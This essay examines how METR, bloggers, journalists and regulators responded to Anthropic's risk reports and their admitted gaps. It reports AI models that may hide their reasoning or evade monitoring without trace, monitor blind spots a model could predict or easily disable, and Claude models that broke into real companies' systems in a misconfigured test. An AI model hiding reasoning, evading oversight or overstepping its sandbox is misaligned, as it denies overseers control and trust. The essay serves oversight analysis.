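Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Two covered sabotage by the models, and the third covered models that automate scientific research. METR's reviewers know the subject, spent weeks on each document and saw unpublished material, so they resemble a real auditor more closely than the participants in any of the experiments on readers do. They also listed their objections one by one, so a reader of the reviews can compare their responses to gaps Anthropic admitted with their responses to gaps they found themselves.

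### Separate marks for clarity and proof

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges each major claim on three measures. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have cleared up. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about the strength of its evidence. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on the report or anything else it knows.

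A developer can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a developer admits in its report that nobody has tested its monitoring by staging sabotage, METR should have few complaints on the information measure, but it could still find that the argument fails without such a test. METR might agree with the claim anyway if it knew from other sources that the model was too weak to sabotage anything. The measures overlap, because a developer that admits its evidence is weak is also being realistic about it, which should help its mark for rigour.

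METR also grades each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. METR marks a claim "sufficient" if it finds no issues worse than minor. It found no critical issues in any of the three documents. The table shows its marks for each document's main conclusion.

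| Review | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Significant issue | Significant issue | Agree |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Significant issue | Agree |
| May 2026: automated research, as first received | Significant issue | Significant issue | Agree |
| May 2026: automated research, with expected corrections | Sufficient | Significant issue | Agree |

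In every review, METR agreed with Anthropic but found significant problems with its reasoning. Only the mark for information changed between reviews. The marks are coarse, since one significant issue counts the same as five, but reporting only that METR agreed would leave out most of what it wrote.

### Putting silence in writing

An outside evaluator can misread its results if it lacks information that the developer has. To address this, METR uses an assurance checklist of assumptions that the developer must confirm or decline to confirm, with a brief explanation for each. METR first used one in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, so that confidence rested partly on the company's own statements.

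Anthropic's checklist included the assumption that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken the abilities METR was assessing. A second assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous those abilities could be. The second is close to saying "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom's buyer needs to be able to check but usually can't.

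A developer that leaves something out of a report can claim it didn't seem relevant, but it can't use that excuse for a false answer to a direct question. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that more people could spot a false one, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is a weak check on a large company, and the public cannot see the answers.

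The checklist did expose one important error. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. Training that penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts may teach it to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

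METR cited the training pressure as one reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, though it "mostly" agreed with the claim. It accepted the report's overall conclusion and recorded no loss of trust in Anthropic's other answers, but its review had no rating for such trust. According to Bowman and colleagues, working with METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers also contributed to changes in how the company trains its models, which were meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

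The first answer looks like a mistake, since Anthropic's own investigation overturned it. If so, a rule requiring developers to list every known gap would not have caught it. The Nimrod's safety case also contained errors that its writers did not suspect. Here, an outsider helped by asking a specific question and then asking for the details.

### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier draft of the October review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped. METR says Anthropic addressed many of them in its published report, and others in conversation or in writing. METR does not say how many were dropped because Anthropic added evidence and how many because it reworded a claim.

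Of the remaining 12, 10 concerned reasoning and 2 concerned missing information. One of the 10 was that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. A reader needs to know this to judge how much an admitted gap matters.

METR also wanted Anthropic to better support its claims of having found no concerning incidents. METR suggested looking harder for incidents and testing the monitors on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

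The fall in the number of issues is good evidence that reviewing improved the report. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own candour, because the final text includes corrections that METR prompted. Keserlioglu and colleagues found that journal reviewers have a similar effect on limitations sections.

### The same report, three weeks apart

This is easier to see in the second exercise because METR published reviews of two versions of the same report. Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and answered questions on more than two dozen points. After reading METR's draft review, Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the February version, and a second METR review with the same title covers the March version.

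| | 11 February version | 3 March version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Claim that the model could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Overall conclusion that the risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

The two significant issues that disappeared were ones Anthropic could fix by rewriting. METR had objected that one argument focused on a single stage of training, and that the report was vague about which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Five of the six remaining issues required better evidence or further analysis, which is hard to produce in three weeks. For the sixth, METR asked only that Anthropic list another assumption, about how other AI companies use Anthropic's models.

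The reviews also record how METR responded to three admissions. Anthropic made the first in the report itself, writing that staff had failed to bring out the model's full ability in one test and that it therefore had little confidence in the result. METR still wanted to know the result. Anthropic told METR privately that the model had scored low, and METR dropped the issue. Anthropic then added information to the March version that led METR to delete the entry. An admission like this apparently makes an expert want to see the data behind it.

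Anthropic made the second admission in private. It had run an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that a basic check by staff suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. METR wrote that the failure added some uncertainty, but that the check substantially reduced it. This, along with other information from Anthropic, led METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor. The result fits O'Keefe's finding on answered objections, though METR was responding to evidence rather than rhetoric.

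The third admission concerned Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

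This is the clearest example in the three reviews of an admission changing an expert's belief in other claims, and it lowered that belief. In the ten-claim example, admissions raised belief in the other claims because they showed that the developer was candid. METR was already exchanging confidential information with Anthropic, so it probably learned little about the company's honesty from one more disclosure. It did learn that a flawed experiment had got past Anthropic's checks, which is evidence about the company's competence.

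The type of gap probably matters too. Anthropic admitted a fault in a test it had run and published. If a developer admits instead that it never ran a test, readers learn less about how carefully it runs the tests it reports. METR also described the effect on it as small and recorded the matter as a minor issue.

METR took some problems more seriously when Anthropic's assessment had missed them. It knew of several mild kinds of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had not caught, some of which outsiders had found. METR inferred that other, possibly worse, behaviour might also have escaped notice, and recorded this as a significant issue. That fits the experiments in which a source lost more trust when somebody else exposed a flaw than when the source disclosed it. However, the missed behaviour also bore directly on Anthropic's central argument, so METR might have taken it just as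 seriously if Anthropic had disclosed all of it.

The public knows about the failed scan and the flawed experiments because METR wrote about them. METR notes that Anthropic shared information in correspondence that does not appear in the risk report, and that METR did not assess whether it should have been included. In its summary of the exercise, METR recommends reading its review of the February version because that review covers the report as METR first received it. This is sensible advice for anyone trying to judge Anthropic's own candour.

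In agreeing, METR also relied partly on evidence from outside the report. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR would have been less confident in its conclusion otherwise.

### A survey of sixteen people

Evidence from outside the report mattered more in METR's next review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

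The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, that this was unlikely (below a 50 per cent chance). Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

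In its original review, METR found a significant issue with the information because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, four of them after a follow-up, and that one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. In that version, it removed this issue and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest", and marked the information "sufficient".

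The correction made the report more accurate but barely changed the strength of the evidence. If 17 per cent of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). With 15 answers, the equivalent share of researchers is 18 per cent. The participants may well not have been a random sample.

The wording of the answer options was a bigger problem. Someone who saw a 2 per cent chance and someone who saw a 45 per cent chance would both have chosen "unlikely". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same result, although 40 per cent is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

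METR had other objections that the correction did not touch:

- The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
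- METR's own research on software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate it first.
- A model could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its overall direction, so ruling out full automation was not enough.

Some of these are minor, but four significant issues remained in the second version, all about rigour. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, although it thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone.

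An expert's agreement with a report is therefore a poor measure of whether the report persuaded them. METR would presumably have believed about the same things about Opus 4.6 if Anthropic had never run the survey. Reviewers of a model that a company uses only internally would have no such public record, so they would have to rely much more on what the developer could show them.

Anthropic did help METR find fault with the survey. It had published the first answers of all five dissenters in the model's system card, and METR had already used them in March to criticise another document's overstated claim that "0 of 16" participants thought the model was close to the threshold. A company that had published only the final count would have escaped that criticism.

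### What the reviews can establish

These three reviews all cover one developer and come from one reviewer. Anthropic volunteered for them, and a company with worse safety practices might not have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it is METR's own assessment of the danger from AI agents inside those companies, not a review of each company's account of its own risks. It therefore doesn't compare a developer that admits gaps with one that does not.

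The two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report come closest to an experiment, but Anthropic changed many passages at once, and METR knew it was reading a revision of a report it had criticised. METR also rated only claims and arguments. It commented on Anthropic's honesty or competence only occasionally, as in its remark about the flawed experiments.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. Both parties had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the reviews or veto them. It vetoed neither review. METR reworded one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and Anthropic redacted nothing in May. METR could announce that it was doing each review, so if Anthropic had blocked one, people could have noticed it was missing.

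OpenAI used this arrangement too. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who needs approval might soften criticism without being asked. METR's blunt verdict on the staff survey suggests that it did not soften much, but only METR knows what it left out. METR has said that it wants developers' control limited to redactions. Later in the year, METR was able to disclose in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

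### How independent is METR?

Some critics think these safeguards matter little because METR is too close to the companies it reviews. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access at any time.

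The financial links are less direct. SE Gyges points out that METR recently received ten million dollars from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, had funded that programme. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the sabotage report that METR reviewed in October 2025. SE Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes that this is unproven.

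METR states on its website that it is funded by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It also discloses that the companies give it significant free use of their models, and it has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. Its funding rules are stricter than those in financial auditing, where the company pays its auditor. But METR has no licence to lose and no investors who can sue it, and it cannot do its work unless developers give it access.

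In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators. Its checklist covers whether an evaluator currently works for the company under review, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join. One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Scientific journals commonly require authors to declare interests from the past few years.

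Closer access could make auditors less independent. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes two experts who worry about friendship instead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to find it hard to criticise people they drink with on Fridays. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and METR's single interview in 2025 suggests that too little contact is a problem as well.

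If METR is biased towards Anthropic, its agreement with the company's conclusions deserves less weight. Its criticisms deserve at least as much weight as they otherwise would, because a friendly reviewer has little reason to invent them. Bias may also have made METR unusually forgiving of the gaps Anthropic admitted. The flawed experiments made METR "slightly" more doubtful of the others. A competitor, or a regulator without ties to Anthropic, might have drawn harsher conclusions.

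METR has also admitted gaps of its own, and two critics believed these admissions and used them to argue that METR is not independent. SE Gyges praises METR's candour but quotes its statement about social ties as the first evidence against it. Bak-Coleman took the example of the job talks from METR's own account of how it did the assessment.

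## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and how it was received

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, which runs to 186 pages and covers the models it had by 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model, which the company calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. Anthropic conceded that some of its claims had weak support, disclosed that a safeguard against biological weapons had been off for eleven months, and raised two of its risk ratings. Bloggers, journalists and METR studied the report and reacted to different parts of it.

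### Doubts about the main argument

Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Several other claims take the form "we would have seen signs of this, and we haven't". That reasoning holds only if a model cannot hide the signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

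It then lists four limitations:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic is admitting here that these claims are weakly supported, rather than that it has not tested them. It has tested for covert capabilities, for example by checking how well models reason without writing the reasoning down. But a model able to hide things might have hidden them from the tests, which is Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural evidence in general. The limitations also vary in usefulness. Any developer could write that abilities may change suddenly. The doubt about covert capabilities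 is much more informative, because it concerns the claim that supports most of the others. Here Anthropic made clear which evidence was critical, after METR complained in October 2025 that it had not.

An appendix on monitoring is more specific. Other Claude models read much of what Anthropic's models do inside the company, and staff review about 50 suspicious cases a week. Anthropic wrote that this system misses some work by AI agents in ways a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch it off. When it asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the system's main weaknesses, they did not mention these. That is reassuring only if the models answered honestly. Anthropic also published test results for the monitoring, some of them poor. A second stage that cuts false alarms about 185-fold also discarded most of the genuine alarms in two cases.

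### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for training. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning.

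Once it knew, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potentially harmful uses as well as innocent ones.

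This search could have found an attacker, so it at least partly tested the claim that nobody misused the gap. The search was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. If one in ten of those had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 4 per cent of the time, so the sample makes widespread misuse unlikely but could easily miss a few cases. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors, which would have made those transcripts a good place to hide misuse. Nobody would have read a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

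Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also publicly wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". METR had reasoned the same way about Anthropic's flawed experiments, when one fault made it slightly more suspicious of the rest.

### Two higher ratings

The filters were still off in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Its staff had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and in August they revised the February rating to "low". The February report could not have disclosed this gap, because its writers did not know about it. The Nimrod's safety case had the same problem with fire suppression equipment that did not exist.

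Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", for a different reason. It thought its arguments "likely still support" the older rating, but wanted to allow for extra uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic had disclosed three such incidents on 30 July.

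The decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to a review of the draft by Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the model access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model produced the review in 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it.

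The review calls the draft candid and largely faithful, but makes three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which matters because a model can learn to pass a test it has already seen. Anthropic had also entirely redacted an incident that the model judged among the most informative about alignment, although it could have included a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway.

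The review's praise deserves little weight, because a model with hidden goals would have an incentive to approve a report that found none. Its criticisms are more valuable, since Anthropic's staff could check them against the company's records and agreed with them. Outsiders still can't judge how much the criticisms matter, because they know that part of the argument is too reassuring but not by how much.

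### More trust in Anthropic, less in its argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had been sceptical of risk reports and now says he was wrong. His view of this report was moderately positive because he had assumed that Anthropic would have made mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, and he had not expected it to publish them all.

The same failure can therefore raise one reader's trust and lower another's. A reader who thinks nine in ten frontier developers have had a lapse as serious as the filter failure learns little from the lapse itself and more from Anthropic's decision to publish it. A reader who had guessed one in ten learns mainly that Anthropic is less careful than they supposed.

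The argument itself, however, left Mowshowitz modestly less confident that the risk was low. He assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments for low risk, and he had expected them to be stronger. He called them "anti-reassuring". Milgrom's sceptical buyer reasons similarly about a salesman who shows only his best evidence. Mowshowitz still agreed with several of the individual claims, so he objected mostly to the support for them.

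He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. One of his examples is the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to be misaligned. Anthropic rated this risk "low" but said its arguments probably supported a rating of "very low" for overall risk, which includes it. They could not have, because the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", though he acknowledges that nobody has strictly defined these words.

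Even a specific admission can be easy to misread. Anthropic reported that a METR staff member had attacked its monitoring and found new weaknesses, but "none as severe as the ones we were already aware of". Mowshowitz at first took this as good news. While he was editing his post, an AI model flagged the less comforting implication that Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses than a skilled outsider had found. Anthropic should have stated this first if it wanted to inform readers.

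### What the news coverage chose

The Next Web considered the filter failure the most serious thing in the report and put it in the headline, noting that most coverage had led with the misalignment rating instead. That choice reflects news judgment and doesn't measure belief in Anthropic's claims, but The Next Web also gave the company some credit for candour. It said that safety reports correcting earlier ones are uncommon, and it accepted Anthropic's account of a second lapse, in which contractors used a stolen key to reach models outside their assigned work.

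The Next Web still wanted an outside audit, publication of the redacted incident in some form, and evidence that other developers were checking their own filters. Anthropic's oversight trust could have demanded an external review of the report but had not, which Mowshowitz also criticised.

A security blogger, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called the revised February rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change appears deep in the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's report, where a reader skimming could miss it. An admission placed there is public, but it helps or harms the company's reputation only after someone else draws attention to it.

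### METR on misalignment

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which gives METR's view of the misalignment argument. They call the review relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that METR has since begun to receive. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

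METR's best guess was that the "low" rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk. METR's earlier reviews had also accepted the conclusion but found serious fault with the argument.

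The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and METR concluded from them that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had already conceded in the public version that a clever model could predict some of the gaps and that monitoring was easy to disable, but a reader who took those admissions as the full extent of the problem would still have been too optimistic.

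Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons. Readers could not have told from its silence whether the examples were good or bad news, but someone independent had seen them and could report which they were.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's treatment of automated research shows that a doubt in the private version of a report can be missing from the public one. The company's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

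Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

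The public sentence is hard to call false because it matches Anthropic's central estimate, but it reads as a finding that the company had not reached the threshold. The private version left that open. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range does little harm to trust in a number or its source, so Anthropic probably would have risked little trust among ordinary readers by publishing one. It may have risked more among readers who wanted to know whether it had crossed the threshold.

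In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to give warning before the danger arrived. Still, a company that had admitted it might have crossed the threshold would have faced harder questions about its plans.

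Anthropic offered other evidence that its models could not yet replace its researchers. It built a test from problems its staff had already solved, and Model 2 found the underlying cause of 62.8 per cent of them. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. These scores are easier to check over time than the opinions of the 16 employees surveyed in February, which METR had found to be inadequate support. But only Anthropic has the problems, so the result has been tested but not independently verified.

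### Evidence that only METR could see

METR reviewed the automated research section as part of a larger investigation, for which Anthropic gave it extensive private data. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could have used the confidential details to move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

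Readers learn more from this redaction than from an ordinary omission. They know that Anthropic removed something, why it says it did so, and that METR's conclusions depended on it. METR had secured the right to tell them this. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine the evidence, and an outsider with the same data might well have reached a different view.

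Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against relying on this kind of trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets scientists form their own views and makes it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Critics who doubt METR's independence, such as SE Gyges, have particular reason to want the evidence published.

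Cotra also thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If so, marking them as untested helps only a little, because a developer would first have to replace a claim like "risk is low" with one precise enough to test, such as "our monitoring catches nine in ten staged acts of sabotage."

After the November assessment, Cotra personally thought Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) changed his views only slightly, because he had already expected such acceleration. He thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence was stronger than the public evidence. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it, though he would have liked fewer. But he was not content to let Anthropic decide what to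 disclose, and he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

### Which admission moved which reader

| Reader | Doubts about a claim | Past failures | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Trusted the argument less | Trusted Anthropic's openness more | Thought "low" was the minimum and leaned towards "medium" |
| The Next Web | Did not mention the four limitations | Made the filter failure its main story | Reported both changes and noted how rare a correction is |
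| METR | Found the misalignment argument far from adequate | Did not review the section on biological weapons | Agreed that misalignment risk was probably "low" |

Readers seem to have learned the most about Anthropic from the past failures, because outsiders could not have guessed the details. An expert could have written most of the four limitations without seeing the report. Similarly, in the American evidence on critical audit matters, share prices fell mainly when the matter was unexpected.

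The higher ratings had less effect than one might expect. Mowshowitz and METR both judged the risk independently, then compared their answers with Anthropic's. For readers like these, a changed rating mainly shows whether the company is willing to make an unwelcome revision. The correction matters more to someone who relies on the rating because they can't assess the argument, since they now know that the previous rating was wrong for six months.

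The table also mixes different kinds of response. Mowshowitz described how his beliefs changed, METR stated what it believed after reading the report, and a newspaper's choice of headline reveals little about belief. None of them rated Anthropic's credibility before and after reading, as participants in an experiment would have.

### Officials and rivals

Officials seem to have reacted very little in public. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, but an AI system wrote it, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organisation's views. The entry does illustrate a disadvantage of candour, because publishing a risk report got Anthropic listed in an incident database, while a developer that publishes nothing leaves the database nothing to record.

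Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some rivals may have checked privately. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' system cards and risk reports to see how others handle practical problems such as monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy. A rival could therefore respond to the filter failure by testing its own contractor platforms without disclosing that it had.

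### One report from a company people already had views about

Readers already had opinions about Anthropic when they came to this report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a frustrating company that has made some costly decisions for safety and others that deeply disappointed him. He quotes a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei listed the company's extensive reports among the things it had done for safety at real commercial cost. Calvin's criticisms included a letter to Congress that blamed the hacking incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

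A reader who had followed all this would find it hard to say how much of their trust came from the August report. The report is also an imperfect example of voluntary candour, because Anthropic's own policy requires regular risk reports, it knew that METR would examine parts of this one, and by late October it had filed to sell shares to the public, which gives any company reasons to get bad news out early. If a developer with no record of publishing its failures had released the same report, readers might have been more surprised and given the developer more credit, or they might have suspected it of admitting something this bad only to hide something worse.

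Anthropic's next step also drew suspicion, despite the company's candour about the filters. In September Amodei promised to embed METR's evaluators in the company. SE Gyges wrote that presenting this as a meaningful check was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. Any credit from the August report may fade further, as credit did among the investors in Mercer's experiment.

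The largest uncertainty is whether Anthropic left out the worst, a caveat Mowshowitz attached to his praise. Anthropic itself may not know. On 9 September, less than a month after the report, it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, from January 2026, that its original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff had come across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to send to METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

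## How regulators and courts treat companies that admit gaps

A regulator's trust in a developer is easier to measure than a blogger's, because regulators can act on distrust by inspecting the developer, fining it or demanding its files. How often they inspect a company, for example, shows how far they trust it. The best measurements come from pollution control. AI laws are too new to have produced any, but lawsuits and investigations begun in 2026 give some idea of how an admission might hurt or help a developer.

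### Factories that reported themselves

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that report their own violations of environmental rules. A company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities reported themselves.

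Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had reported their own violations, and that those companies later had better compliance and environmental performance. They conclude that the reduced enforcement was warranted.

An earlier working paper, Toffel and Short (2008), compares facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that reported themselves with others that did not. The two groups differ, partly because many facilities report themselves after a recent inspection, so Toffel and Short matched each self-reporting facility with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. Toffel and Short followed both groups from two years before the report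 to five years after it. In the table, a clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the report or the two years before.

| Change after self-reporting, relative to matched facilities | All | Clean record | Past violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |
| Accidental toxic releases per year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, which could be chance |

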